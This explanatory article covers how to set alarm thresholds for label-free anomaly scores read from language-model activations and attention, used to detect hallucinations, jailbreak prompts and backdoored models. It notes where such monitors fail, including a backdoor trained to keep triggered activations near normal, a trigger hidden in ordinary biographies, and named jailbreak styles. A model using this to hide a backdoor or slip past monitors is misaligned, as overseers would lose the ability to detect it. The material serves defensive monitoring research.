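# Setting alarm thresholds for unsupervised anomaly signals inside language models

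## What an internal anomaly signal is and what a threshold does

Anomaly detection means picking out cases that look unlike the ordinary ones. Banks use it on card payments, and engineers use it on turbine vibrations. Researchers also apply it to the numbers that a large language model computes while it reads and writes text. They hope that a false answer, a manipulated prompt or a hidden flaw in the model leaves a trace in those numbers, and that software can detect the trace before anyone has collected examples of the problem. Any such scheme needs a threshold, a score above which an alarm goes off. The threshold determines how many problems the operator catches and how many false alarms the operator receives.

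### From text to activations and probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). To generate text, the software draws a token from the model's next-token distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

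Between the text and the probabilities lies a stack of layers. At each token the model holds a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers in a mid-sized model, and each layer adds something to it. The vector at a given layer and token is an activation, or hidden state. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next as

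*h*(layer ℓ) = *h*(layer ℓ − 1) + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward update transforms the information already at the current token. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these numbers into next-token probabilities, which are positive and add up to one.

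The intermediate layers carry usable information well before the model outputs a word. Lombardo and colleagues trained small maps to read a next-token guess from each layer of two 32-billion-parameter models. After the first layer, the model's final top choice already ranked first about 20% of the time, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. A monitor can read the layers' activations with little extra computation because the model has already produced them. Using a second language model to read the text adds delay and cost, so *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) presents reading activations as a promising alternative.

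An anomaly score condenses all this into one number per case, which is larger when the case looks less like normal data. Entropy, for example, measures how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities, so it is low after "The capital of France is" and high after "My favourite colour is". Other scores use the eigenvalues of attention maps (the tables of weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones) or the distance between a hidden state and the usual hidden states.

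### Normal examples alone, or labels

A supervised probe is a small classifier trained on activations from cases labelled good or bad to give the bad cases higher scores. It is usually a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a somewhat larger probe, with about 350,000 adjustable parameters, trained on more than a million labelled chunks of conversation to recognise help with cyberattacks.

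A label-free detector summarises only normal examples, for instance by the mean and covariance of their activations, and scores a new case by how badly it fits that summary. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, argue that listing known threats is a cat-and-mouse game, and that a defender does better to learn what acceptable prompts look like and flag any significant deviation. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, add that labelled unsafe examples go out of date as new attacks and kinds of harm appear.

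The term "label-free" is slightly inaccurate, because someone still has to confirm that the normal examples are normal, and in practice people can do this only for cases they can check. An entropy score can be computed from the model's own probabilities without such examples, but an operator still needs them to decide how much entropy is too much.

### What the signals are meant to catch

The most obvious target is a false answer, or hallucination. If a model lacks the facts, its probabilities may spread over several answers, which raises the entropy. Another target is jailbreak prompts, which are worded to draw out material the model would otherwise refuse to produce. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on twelve families of jailbreak prompts, including requests with an optimised string of characters at the end, requests in Zulu and requests rewritten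 to be persuasive.

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input, and then does what an attacker trained it to do. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that outputs "airplane" either because the picture has the features of an airplane or because it has a small checkerboard pattern on it. The output is the same, but the model reaches it by a different internal route. Looking for unusual routes is called mechanistic anomaly detection. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, laid out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Its main example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. The model may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, or because a thief will tamper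 with the cameras, and the task is to notice when the usual explanation no longer applies. ARC recommends backdoors as a test case because they are easy to create and it is easy to tell whether a detection method works.

Quirky models serve the same purpose for wrong answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name is "Bob". In their addition task, the model labels sums as true or false. Under "Bob" it should accept a sum only if the first digit of the result is one too high, so it should accept 52 + 31 = 93 and reject 52 + 31 = 83. In another task, the "Bob" rule is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another by checking for words such as "not" and "never". Someone could plausibly follow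 these rules by mistake, and the models stand in for a capable system whose answers go wrong under conditions its supervisors do not recognise. The label-free detector gets only easy questions under "Alice" as its normal data. It then has to flag hard questions under "Bob" without flagging hard questions under "Alice".

When each side has only one name, a detector can do well at this by reacting to the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected this was happening, so they replaced the two names with sixteen "Alice-like" and sixteen "Bob-like" ones and kept the test names out of the detector's normal data. For the model and detector they compared, performance improved on only one task and became much worse on many. It seems that some of the earlier success came from reacting to an unfamiliar name and had little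 to do with faulty reasoning.

### The decision rule and its three sources of data

Whatever the score, the decision takes the same form. In the notation of Tehabsim and colleagues:

raise an alarm if *s*(*x*; *R*) > τ

Let *x* be the case being scored, *s* the anomaly score, *R* the reference data and τ (tau) the threshold. The reference data are the examples used to build the score, such as those that supply the mean and covariance for a label-free detector or the labelled training set for a probe. Calibration data are separate examples used only to choose τ. The operator usually chooses a false-alarm budget, α, and sets τ so that at most that share of the normal calibration examples score above it. Deployment traffic is the unlabelled data that arrives afterwards, while τ stays fixed.

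Keeping the calibration data separate from the reference data matters because anomaly scores tend to be lower on the examples used to fit them than on fresh ones. An operator who calibrates on the reference data will therefore tend to set τ too low and get more false alarms than planned. Changing the calibration data affects only τ, while changing the reference data affects the scores and therefore τ. Real users' traffic may not resemble either set, so the realised false-positive rate, the share of normal deployment traffic that raises an alarm, may differ a good deal from α.

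Alarms can be counted per token, message, session or task, and the operator has to choose this alarm unit first. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built scores every token and raises an alarm at the first token above the threshold. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of harmless traces (whole recorded conversations) raised an alarm, and they report that it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, where a chunk is a single request, action or explanation. Both measures are sensible, but they use different units, so readers can't work out from them what share of harmful conversations the probe would catch. Rates can also change greatly from one unit to another. If one harmless token in a thousand crossed the threshold, independently of the rest, about 63% of harmless thousand-token conversations would contain a false alarm. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real figure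 would be lower, though still far above one in a thousand.

### Ten cases and a moving threshold

The table below shows ten requests to a chat assistant and their anomaly scores, all made up. Six of the requests are normal and four are real problems. The alarm unit is the request.

| Request | Score | In truth | τ = 8.0 | τ = 6.5 | τ = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Tax question in Faroese | 9.1 | normal | alarm | alarm | alarm |
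| B. Jailbreak ending in a string of odd characters | 8.4 | problem | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| C. Jailbreak in a home-made cipher | 7.7 | problem | – | alarm | alarm |
| D. Jailbreak dressed up as a play | 6.9 | problem | – | alarm | alarm |
| E. Summary of a long contract | 6.0 | normal | – | – | alarm |
| F. Bug in a short program | 5.2 | normal | – | – | alarm |
| G. Recipe for lentil soup | 4.1 | normal | – | – | alarm |
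| H. Polite request for a forged invoice | 3.3 | problem | – | – | alarm |
| I. Translation of a menu | 2.5 | normal | – | – | – |
| J. Capital of France | 1.2 | normal | – | – | – |
| **False-positive rate** | | | 1/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 |
| **True-positive rate** | | | 1/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| **Precision** | | | 1/2 | 3/4 | 4/8 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real problems that do. Precision is the share of alarms that are real problems. Lowering the threshold from 8.0 to 6.5 catches two more jailbreaks without adding false alarms. Lowering it again to 3.0 catches the forged invoice but also causes false alarms on the contract, the bug and the soup.

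AUROC, the figure that research papers quote most often, is the chance that a random problem scores above a random normal case, so it does not depend on the threshold. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a problem and a normal case, and the problem scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. Mallen and colleagues explain in a footnote that they report AUROC to avoid picking an arbitrary threshold, and that in practice the choice would depend on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

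Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it doesn't show how many problems a detector catches at the false-alarm rate an operator can accept. If the operator can accept no false alarms, the threshold has to be 9.1 or higher, and the detector catches nothing. Now suppose another detector ranks two of the problems above every normal case, a third above three of the normal cases and the last above two. It also ranks the problem higher in 17 of the 24 pairs, so it has the same AUROC, yet it can catch half the problems without a false alarm. Tehabsim and colleagues found a severe real case. A detector with an AUROC of 0.918 against a family of suffix attacks on Llama-3 caught one attack prompt in 500 when the threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms. The attacks typically scored above most normal prompts but below the threshold.

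AUROC also leaves out the base rate, the share of cases that are real problems. If there were a hundred times as many normal requests with the same spread of scores, the threshold of 6.5 would produce 100 false alarms and 3 true ones, but FPR, TPR and AUROC would stay the same.

### Unfamiliar and harmful are different things

Requests A and H show a problem that no threshold can fix. A label-free score measures how unfamiliar something is relative to the normal examples, but unfamiliar requests can be harmless, like the Faroese tax question, and harmful ones can look familiar, like the forged invoice. ARC makes a related distinction between odd inputs and odd processing, since a model can behave anomalously on "perfectly-innocuous samples" and normally on outliers. Even a detector that recognised unusual processing perfectly would therefore not show whether that processing did any damage.

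Chen and colleagues give an example of harmless but unfamiliar inputs. They built a detector from safe data, then added two harmless collections that were missing from that data. These were HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the likeliest continuation of an everyday situation, and a set of ordinary requests for help. On the smallest of their six models, the AUROC for telling unsafe inputs from this wider pool of harmless ones was 0.265. This means a random unsafe input outscored a random harmless one only about a quarter of the time, which is worse than chance. They note that harmless inputs that are scarce in the normal data may score high "regardless of their safety".

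*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of outputs that are harmful but familiar. It took trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly, added a harmless preamble, such as a child asking for help with a big school project, and kept the cases in which the answer came out wrong. The model gave many of these wrong answers with high certainty. Even at the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were classified as certain, and many correct answers were classified as uncertain. Sampling several answers and comparing their meanings does not necessarily help, because if they all make the same mistake, the comparison rates it as reliable (*Semantic Energy*, 2025). A model can produce a falsehood as fluently as a fact, and entropy measures "generation confidence, not factual truth" (*Epistemic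 Observability in Language Models*, 2026).

Moving the threshold only trades false alarms for missed problems, or the reverse. In the table, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging the Faroese taxpayer misses all four problems, and the operator can't catch the forger without also raising a false alarm on the soup case. To make the forger score higher than the soup case, the operator needs a different score or different reference data.

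## Computing the signals: entropy, spectral statistics and distance from normal activations

An operator choosing a score should check both how well it detects problems and how it behaves on normal cases. A long upper tail among normal scores forces the threshold up, and a score that grows with text length needs separate thresholds for short and long texts. Some scores take so few values that no threshold gives the false-alarm rate the operator wants.

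### Entropy of the next token

Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token probabilities at one position in the text:

*H* = − Σ *p*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*)

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the first contributes 0.095 and the others 0.150 each, for a total of about 0.39 nats. Four equally likely tokens give ln 4, or 1.39 nats. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) gives the range of entropy as zero to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 11.5 nats for 100,000 tokens. If a commercial service returns only the *k* most likely tokens, the maximum falls to ln *k*, so a threshold computed from full probabilities doesn't apply.

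Computing token entropy needs no extra run of the model and no reference data. The result depends on the decoding temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the software draws a token. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) includes the temperature in its definition of token entropy. Raising the temperature raises the entropy at almost every position, so an operator who changes the temperature has to recalibrate. The same paper stresses that entropy is a property of a position in the text, not of the word that appears there. In hardware-description code, the keyword "begin" can have low entropy in one place and high entropy in another, according to *EARL* (2025).

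Normal token entropies are heavily skewed. *EARL* measured more than 210,000 tokens of generated code and found that over 80% had entropies below 0.15 nats, while a small minority exceeded 0.6. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied two collections of mathematical reasoning and found that the top 0.5% of tokens had entropies above about 1.55 nats in one and 1.60 in the other. These high values tend to occur where the text could sensibly continue in several ways, and most are not mistakes, so an alarm on single tokens would go off at many ordinary choices.

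To score a whole answer, software usually takes the mean or the maximum of its token entropies. Villani and colleagues assume for their proofs that the entropies in a normal answer are independent draws from one distribution, though they concede that this is not strictly true. Under that assumption, the mean varies more across short answers than across long ones, so a single high threshold on the mean gives most of its false alarms on short answers. The maximum, by contrast, can only rise as an answer gets longer. With a threshold that 0.5% of normal tokens exceed, about 39% of normal hundred-token answers and 99% of thousand-token ones would raise a false alarm.

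Neither summary uses all the information in the entropies. Villani and colleagues found that the entropy distributions for faithful and hallucinated answers still differed in shape after they removed the difference in mean. Their Calibrated Entropy Score converts the mean and the maximum to positions within the normal distribution, then combines them.

### Semantic entropy

Token entropy also rises when a model has several ways of wording the same answer. Semantic entropy corrects for this by sampling several answers and measuring the spread of their meanings. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 post from a machine-learning group at the University of Oxford, gives the steps:

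1. Sample several answers to the same question. About five is enough.
2. Compute each answer's probability from its tokens' log-probabilities, with an adjustment for length.
3. Put answers with the same meaning in one group. A language model can judge this, or a smaller model can check whether each answer implies the other.
4. Add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

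Suppose four of five equally weighted answers place a museum in Paris, in different words, and the fifth places it in Lyon. Counting each answer as a separate string gives an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. If the answers are grouped by meaning, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.50 nats.

OATML estimates that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer, because of the extra samples and the comparisons between them. The grouping can also go wrong. In one of OATML's examples, some answers gave a full date and others only the year, so the software put them in separate groups and rated a consistent set of answers as uncertain. Harmless questions that invite answers at different levels of detail may therefore score high. OATML also warns that the method misses deliberate deception and errors that the model repeats in every sample.

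Tied scores also limit which false-positive rates an operator can choose. A simpler version of the method needs no token probabilities and in effect counts the answers in each group. Five answers can split into groups of only seven combinations of sizes, so the score can only be 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.95, 1.05, 1.33 or 1.61. If 3% of normal questions score above 0.95 and another 6% score exactly 0.95, the operator can have a false-positive rate of 3% or 9%, but not 5%. Sampling more answers adds possible scores but takes more computation.

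### The spread of hidden states

At each layer, a text of *m* tokens produces *m* activation vectors, and spectral statistics describe how these vectors spread out. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix give the variance along a set of perpendicular directions (Ettori, 2026, *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*). A few large eigenvalues mean that the activations vary mostly along a few directions, while many similar ones mean that they vary along many.

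Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, compare two ways of reducing such a list to one number. Both start from an *m* × *m* matrix *G*, whose entries are the inner products of the activations of each pair of tokens. With λ₁ to λₘ as its eigenvalues:

hidden score = (1/*m*) ln det *G* = (1/*m*) Σ ln λᵢ

matrix entropy = − Σ *q*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ, where *q*ᵢ = λᵢ / Σ λ

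For eigenvalues of 9 and 1, the hidden score is 1.10 and the matrix entropy is 0.33. For eigenvalues of 5 and 5, which have the same sum, they are 1.61 and 0.69. Both scores rise as the activations spread out, but doubling every activation adds 1.39 to the hidden score and leaves the matrix entropy unchanged. A single eigenvalue close to zero can also greatly lower the hidden score. When a text has more tokens than the activation has entries, some eigenvalues are exactly zero and the hidden score has no finite value.

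EigenScore applies the log-determinant to several sampled answers to one question. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) gives the formula as (1/*N*) ln det(Σ + α*I*), where *N* is the number of answers, Σ their covariance matrix, *I* the identity matrix and α a small constant that keeps the eigenvalues above zero. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, averages each answer's activations over its tokens, sets α to 0.001 and uses base-10 logarithms. If all the sampled answers are identical, their covariance is zero and the score is exactly −3. Scores for questions with one obvious answer can therefore cluster at −3.

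The D-Score, from *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026), is the number of singular values of the activation table that lie within a chosen factor of the largest. These singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of *G*. If they are 10, 6, 4 and 0.9 and the factor is 5, the score is 3. Raimondi and colleagues reason that a model reading a false claim may represent both the claim and some evidence against it, and that this adds directions. The score takes less computation than a full decomposition because the calculation can stop once the singular values fall below the cut-off.

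Many texts have the same D-Score because it is a whole number, so Raimondi and colleagues report results at the available threshold whose false-positive rate is closest to 5%. On a collection of annotated factual errors, their best result was with Llama-3-8B, where that threshold caught 18% of the hallucinated texts and the AUROC was 0.67. After they restricted the test to errors the model recognised when asked, the AUROC rose to 0.73. This fits their explanation, although the smaller test had only 118 samples.

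Length complicates all these scores. The D-Score can't exceed the number of tokens, and matrix entropy can't exceed ln *m*, so longer texts can score higher. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer and more variable in length than correct ones, and that length alone often matches or beats more elaborate detectors. A score that grows with length can therefore do well on a benchmark without detecting whether answers are true, and then raise alarms on long, accurate summaries. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of their signal and suggest calibrating separately for texts of different lengths.

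Faulty texts don't always score high, either. Yeats and colleagues wrote correct answers to questions about multiplication, historical dates and word counts, altered them in several ways, and ran them through Llama 3.1 8B. For answers that repeated themselves with contradictory numbers, matrix entropy had an AUROC of 1.00 and the hidden score had one of 0.03. Nearly every faulty answer had a lower hidden score than the normal ones, so only an alarm on low values would catch them. For answers cut off early, the AUROC was 0.39 for matrix entropy and 0.83 for the hidden score. Length may account for part of these results too, since the repeated answers were longer and the cut-off ones shorter.

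Normal scores also vary with the subject of the text. For the largest numerical errors, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on dates and 0.53 on counting. With the three subjects pooled, it fell to 0.57, because normal scores differed more between subjects than the scores of right and wrong answers differed within a subject. Yeats and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing each answer with six copies in which they had slightly changed the number. They subtracted the copies' mean score from the answer's score and divided the result by the standard deviation of the copies' scores. On the smallest errors, this raised the pooled AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96, but it requires six more passes through the model and a way to locate the relevant number.

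### Attention maps as graphs

An attention map can be read as a graph in which each token is a node and the weight of the link from one token to another is the attention from the first to the second. Each layer has many attention heads, each of which produces its own map, so a single text gives hundreds of graphs.

The simplest score, AttentionScore, uses only each token's attention to itself. A token can't attend to later ones, so all entries above the diagonal of the attention map are zero. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are its diagonal entries, so software can read them directly from the map. AttentionScore averages their logarithms over all tokens and heads.

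Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, use the graph's Laplacian instead, a matrix that compares each node's total links with its individual ones. In their version, a token's eigenvalue is the average attention it receives, from itself and later tokens, minus the attention it pays to itself. Take three tokens with these attention weights:

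| | to token 1 | to token 2 | to token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from token 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| from token 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| from token 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Token 1 receives a total attention of 2.1 over three rows, an average of 0.7. Subtracting its attention to itself, 1.0, gives an eigenvalue of −0.3. The same calculation gives 0.35 − 0.4 = −0.05 for token 2 and 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 for token 3. The detector, LapEigvals, is a supervised probe that passes the largest eigenvalues from every head and layer to a logistic regression trained on answers labelled correct or hallucinated.

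The labels make a large difference. On trivia questions with Llama-3.1-8B, AttentionScore had an AUROC of 0.532, barely better than guessing. When Binkowski and colleagues kept the same logarithms separate for each head and trained a classifier on them, the AUROC was 0.842, and LapEigvals reached 0.889. The attention maps evidently contain useful information, but summing over the heads loses most of it. Finding out which heads matter, and in which direction, requires labels.

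Another approach compares the eigenvalues with those of random matrices. Neighbouring eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix tend to be more evenly spaced than independent random numbers. The ratio of the smaller to the larger of two neighbouring gaps is one measure of this. For example, eigenvalues of 1, 2 and 4 have gaps of 1 and 2, so the ratio is 0.5. The average ratio is about 0.536 for the random matrices and 0.386 for independent numbers. *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (Khazem, 2026) averages the attention maps over heads, makes them symmetric and computes the eigenvalues of the Laplacian. Its label-free score measures how far a curve derived from those eigenvalues departs from the average curve for random matrices of the same size. Matching the size should remove some of the effect of text length, though the estimates become noisy below about 16 tokens. The amount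 of computation grows with the cube of the number of tokens, so doubling the length multiplies it by eight.

Over six models and six datasets, Khazem's score had a mean AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.76 for a trained probe on a fuller set of spectral features. Hallucinated answers departed further from the random-matrix curve than correct ones on four of the datasets, but the reverse was true on the two mathematical datasets. Khazem proposes using a little calibration data for each task to decide which direction counts as anomalous, which requires labels. An operator without labels could set an alarm on each tail and split the allowed false-alarm rate equally between them, but the alarm on the wrong tail would catch few problems.

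Random-matrix theory also predicts the covariance of pure noise. For *n* independent vectors of *p* entries with variance 1, where *p* is smaller than *n*, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts nearly all the eigenvalues between (1 − √(*p*/*n*))² and (1 + √(*p*/*n*))². With 400 vectors of 100 entries, the range is 0.25 to 2.25, so an eigenvalue of 5 indicates some real structure. Meaningful text ought to have structure, so such an eigenvalue doesn't indicate trouble. Ettori treats the outlying eigenvalues as information and a drift towards noise as the warning sign. The resulting detector, EigenTrack, follows several such statistics over time and passes them to recurrent classifiers, small networks trained to recognise faulty sequences. The law's limits can't serve directly as alarm thresholds, because neighbouring tokens have related activations, which violates its assumption of independence.

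The word "spectral" therefore covers both label-free scores and trained classifiers:

| Detector | What it reads | How it produces a score | Use of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score, matrix entropy | Activations of one text | Formula | Yeats and colleagues report the best layer, which takes labels to find |
| EigenScore | Activations of several answers | Formula | None for the score |
| D-Score | Activations of one text | Count | Raimondi and colleagues also report the best layer |
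| AttentionScore | Attention maps | Formula | None for the score |
| Random-matrix deviation | Attention maps | Formula | Khazem needs them to fix the direction for each task |
| LapEigvals | Attention maps | Logistic regression | Trained on labels |
| EigenTrack | Activations over time | Recurrent classifier | Trained on labels |

### Distance from normal activations

The scores so far compare a text with a formula. Distance scores compare its activations with those of normal reference examples. The commonest is the Mahalanobis distance:

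*M*(*h*) = √[(*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)]

Here *h* is the activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the normal activations. The formula measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between entries. Suppose normal activations have two uncorrelated entries, with mean zero and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2/2 = 1 and 2/0.5 = 4. The second point scores higher because the first entry of a normal activation is often that far from zero, while the second rarely is.

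For activations with 4,096 entries, the covariance matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers for each layer. Scoring a case takes a similar number of multiplications, which is small compared with the computation needed to run the model. Estimating the matrix is harder, because it has no inverse with 4,096 or fewer examples and an unstable inverse with slightly more. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for finding and removing backdoors, therefore uses a shrunk covariance, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix.

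In high dimensions, normal cases lie far from the mean. If the activations were Gaussian, the squared distance would average 4,096, so a typical normal case would score about 64, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. A case at the mean would score 0 and be very unusual, but an alarm on high values would not flag it. Real traffic mixes languages and subjects and is unlikely to be Gaussian, so the theoretical distribution is a poor guide to the upper tail. Hu and colleagues instead set their threshold from clean validation examples, aiming to reject 5% of normal inputs. In their tests on film reviews with two kinds of inserted trigger, the actual rejection rate for normal inputs ranged from 4.6% to 9.0%.

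A single mean and covariance can also miss gaps in the normal data. Suppose one entry clusters around −5 for English text and around +5 for computer code, with a standard deviation of 1 in each cluster and equal amounts of both. The overall mean is 0, so an input at 0 gets the lowest possible Mahalanobis distance, although it lies five standard deviations from anything normal. A mixture density fits a separate Gaussian to each cluster:

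*s*(*h*) = − ln Σ π(*k*) *N*(*h*; μ(*k*), Σ(*k*))

where π(*k*) is the share of normal examples in cluster *k* and *N* the Gaussian density. The input at 0 now scores high. The price is a covariance matrix for every cluster, with fewer examples to estimate each one.

To compute reconstruction error, the operator trains a small network, called an autoencoder, to compress normal activations into fewer numbers and then rebuild them. The score is the squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of active features, provide related scores. Some extreme activations can still get low scores. If the compression in the two-entry example keeps only the first entry, (0, 2) has an error of 4 and (2, 0) has an error of 0, but (100, 0) also has an error of 0, even though it is 50 standard deviations from the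 mean.

All these scores depend on where an activation lies, so they can miss a problem that leaves activations in their usual range. Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared detectors on Gemma 2 models they had trained with backdoors. When a fixed tag in the prompt triggered the backdoor, and training had continued long enough to establish it firmly, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.943 and reconstruction error 0.956. These fell to 0.554 and 0.454 on a model whose backdoor responded to any user whose biography described a software engineer. An engineer's biography looks much like any other, so the trigger adds little that is unfamiliar. On a third model, trained to keep its triggered activations close to normal ones, the AUROCs were 0.660 and 0.365.

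An operator who computes a distance at every layer has to decide how to combine them. Hu and colleagues pick the three layers that best separate the ordinary categories of the task, such as positive and negative reviews, and take the mean or the maximum of their distances. If 32 layers each raised false alarms on 5% of normal inputs, independently of one another, 81% of normal inputs would trip at least one. If the layers all raised false alarms on the same inputs, only 5% would. Each layer only adds an update to the vector it receives, so the layers' false alarms are correlated and the actual rate lies between these two figures. The operator can't calculate that rate from the layers' separate rates, so the safe course is to combine the distances first and set one threshold on the result.

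### Drift across layers, turns and steps

Distance scores ask where an activation is, and drift scores ask how far it moves. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D²HScore*, select at each layer the tokens that receive the most attention from the last token of the answer. They average those tokens' activations and measure how far the average moves between layers:

drift = [1/(*L* − 1)] Σ ‖*c*(ℓ + 1) − *c*(ℓ)‖

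where *L* is the number of layers and *c*(ℓ) the average at layer ℓ. They combine this with a dispersion score, the mean distance of an answer's token activations from their centre. Neither requires labels.

On school mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B, wrong answers had lower drift (AUROC 0.76) and lower dispersion (AUROC 0.74) than correct ones. An alarm on either signal should therefore fire on low values, unless the operator reverses the sign. The hidden score and the D-Score rely on the opposite pattern, in which false text spreads over more directions. The formulas and tasks differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but an operator can't assume that the direction found for one kind of text holds for another.

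To measure how an activation moves through the model, Hu and colleagues subtract each layer's activation from the next, put the differences in a matrix and divide its largest singular value by the sum of its singular values. A ratio near 1 means that the activation moves almost along a single line through the layers, which they take as a sign of a backdoor. Before combining this ratio with Mahalanobis distances, they subtract each score's mean and divide by its standard deviation, because the ratio always lies between 0 and 1 while the distances have no upper limit.

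The same arithmetic works across the turns of a conversation or the steps of a task. The software stores an activation from the start and measures how far later ones are from it. This distance can grow large for harmless reasons, such as a change of subject, and a conversation has had more chances to change subject by the thirtieth turn than by the second, so the operator should compare thirtieth turns with other thirtieth turns. Successive scores are also strongly correlated, because a conversation that has moved away from its starting point usually stays away. One harmless change of subject can therefore cause a long run of alarms.

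### Neighbour ranks and Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

Raw distances have different scales at different layers. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using ranks instead. Its method, MTK, uses 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts as anchors. The benign anchors include 200 that sound alarming, and the malicious ones are harmful requests with no jailbreak wording.

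For each new prompt, MTK takes the activation of the last token at every layer and sorts all 1,600 anchors by distance from it. If the two nearest are malicious and the third is benign, the nearest benign anchor has rank 3. MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign anchors at each layer, and these averages, from the first layer to the last, form the prompt's trajectory. A benign prompt should stay near benign anchors throughout. A jailbreak prompt tends to come close to the malicious anchors in the middle layers and move towards the benign ones later, as the model turns from refusing to complying.

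An isolation forest of 500 random decision trees turns the trajectory into a score. Each tree splits a sample of benign trajectories at random values until every trajectory is isolated. Unusual trajectories take fewer splits to isolate, so they get higher scores. The threshold is a quantile of the scores of benign prompts.

The forest is trained only on benign trajectories, and MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks. It still needs some labels, because the ranks depend on a supply of prompts known to be malicious. Changing the bank changes every score. In tests on Llama2-7B with three kinds of attack, reducing the anchors on each side from 800 to 200 lowered the mean AUROC from 0.94 to 0.84.

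The average rank can run from 5.5, when the ten nearest anchors are all benign and hold ranks 1 to 10, to 805.5, when all 800 malicious anchors are nearer than any benign one. Many normal prompts are likely to share the minimum at many layers, which leaves the forest little information to distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold on separate validation data. The benign anchors would be a poor substitute because each one is its own nearest anchor, at distance zero, unless the software excludes it.

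Some normal prompts still have very unusual trajectories. Against an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request, MTK caught 93% of attack prompts at a 5% false-positive rate, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. The threshold has to be higher than most attack prompts' scores to exclude the last few normal prompts.

### Functional attribution

Lyons Keenan and colleagues use small changes to the model's weights, rather than activations, to test whether trusted examples can account for what the model did. If two outputs depend on the same internal mechanisms, a change that makes the model worse at one should make it worse at the other.

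The procedure starts with a set of trusted examples. It takes many small, partly random steps around the trained weights to produce a series of slightly different models. For each model, it records the loss on every trusted example, which measures how improbable the correct output is under that model. For the case under test, the correct answer is unknown, so it records the loss on the original model's output instead. The score is the average correlation between the test losses and the trusted losses across these models.

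Suppose four altered models have losses of 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.35 on a trusted example. An output with losses of 0.50, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80 has a correlation of 1 with that example. An output with losses of 0.40, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.40 has a correlation of zero, which suggests that it depends on something else in the model. Lower correlations are more anomalous, so the operator raises an alarm below a threshold or reverses the sign. Lyons Keenan and colleagues prefer correlation to covariance because the losses of anomalous outputs tend to vary more, and that variation could dominate the covariance.

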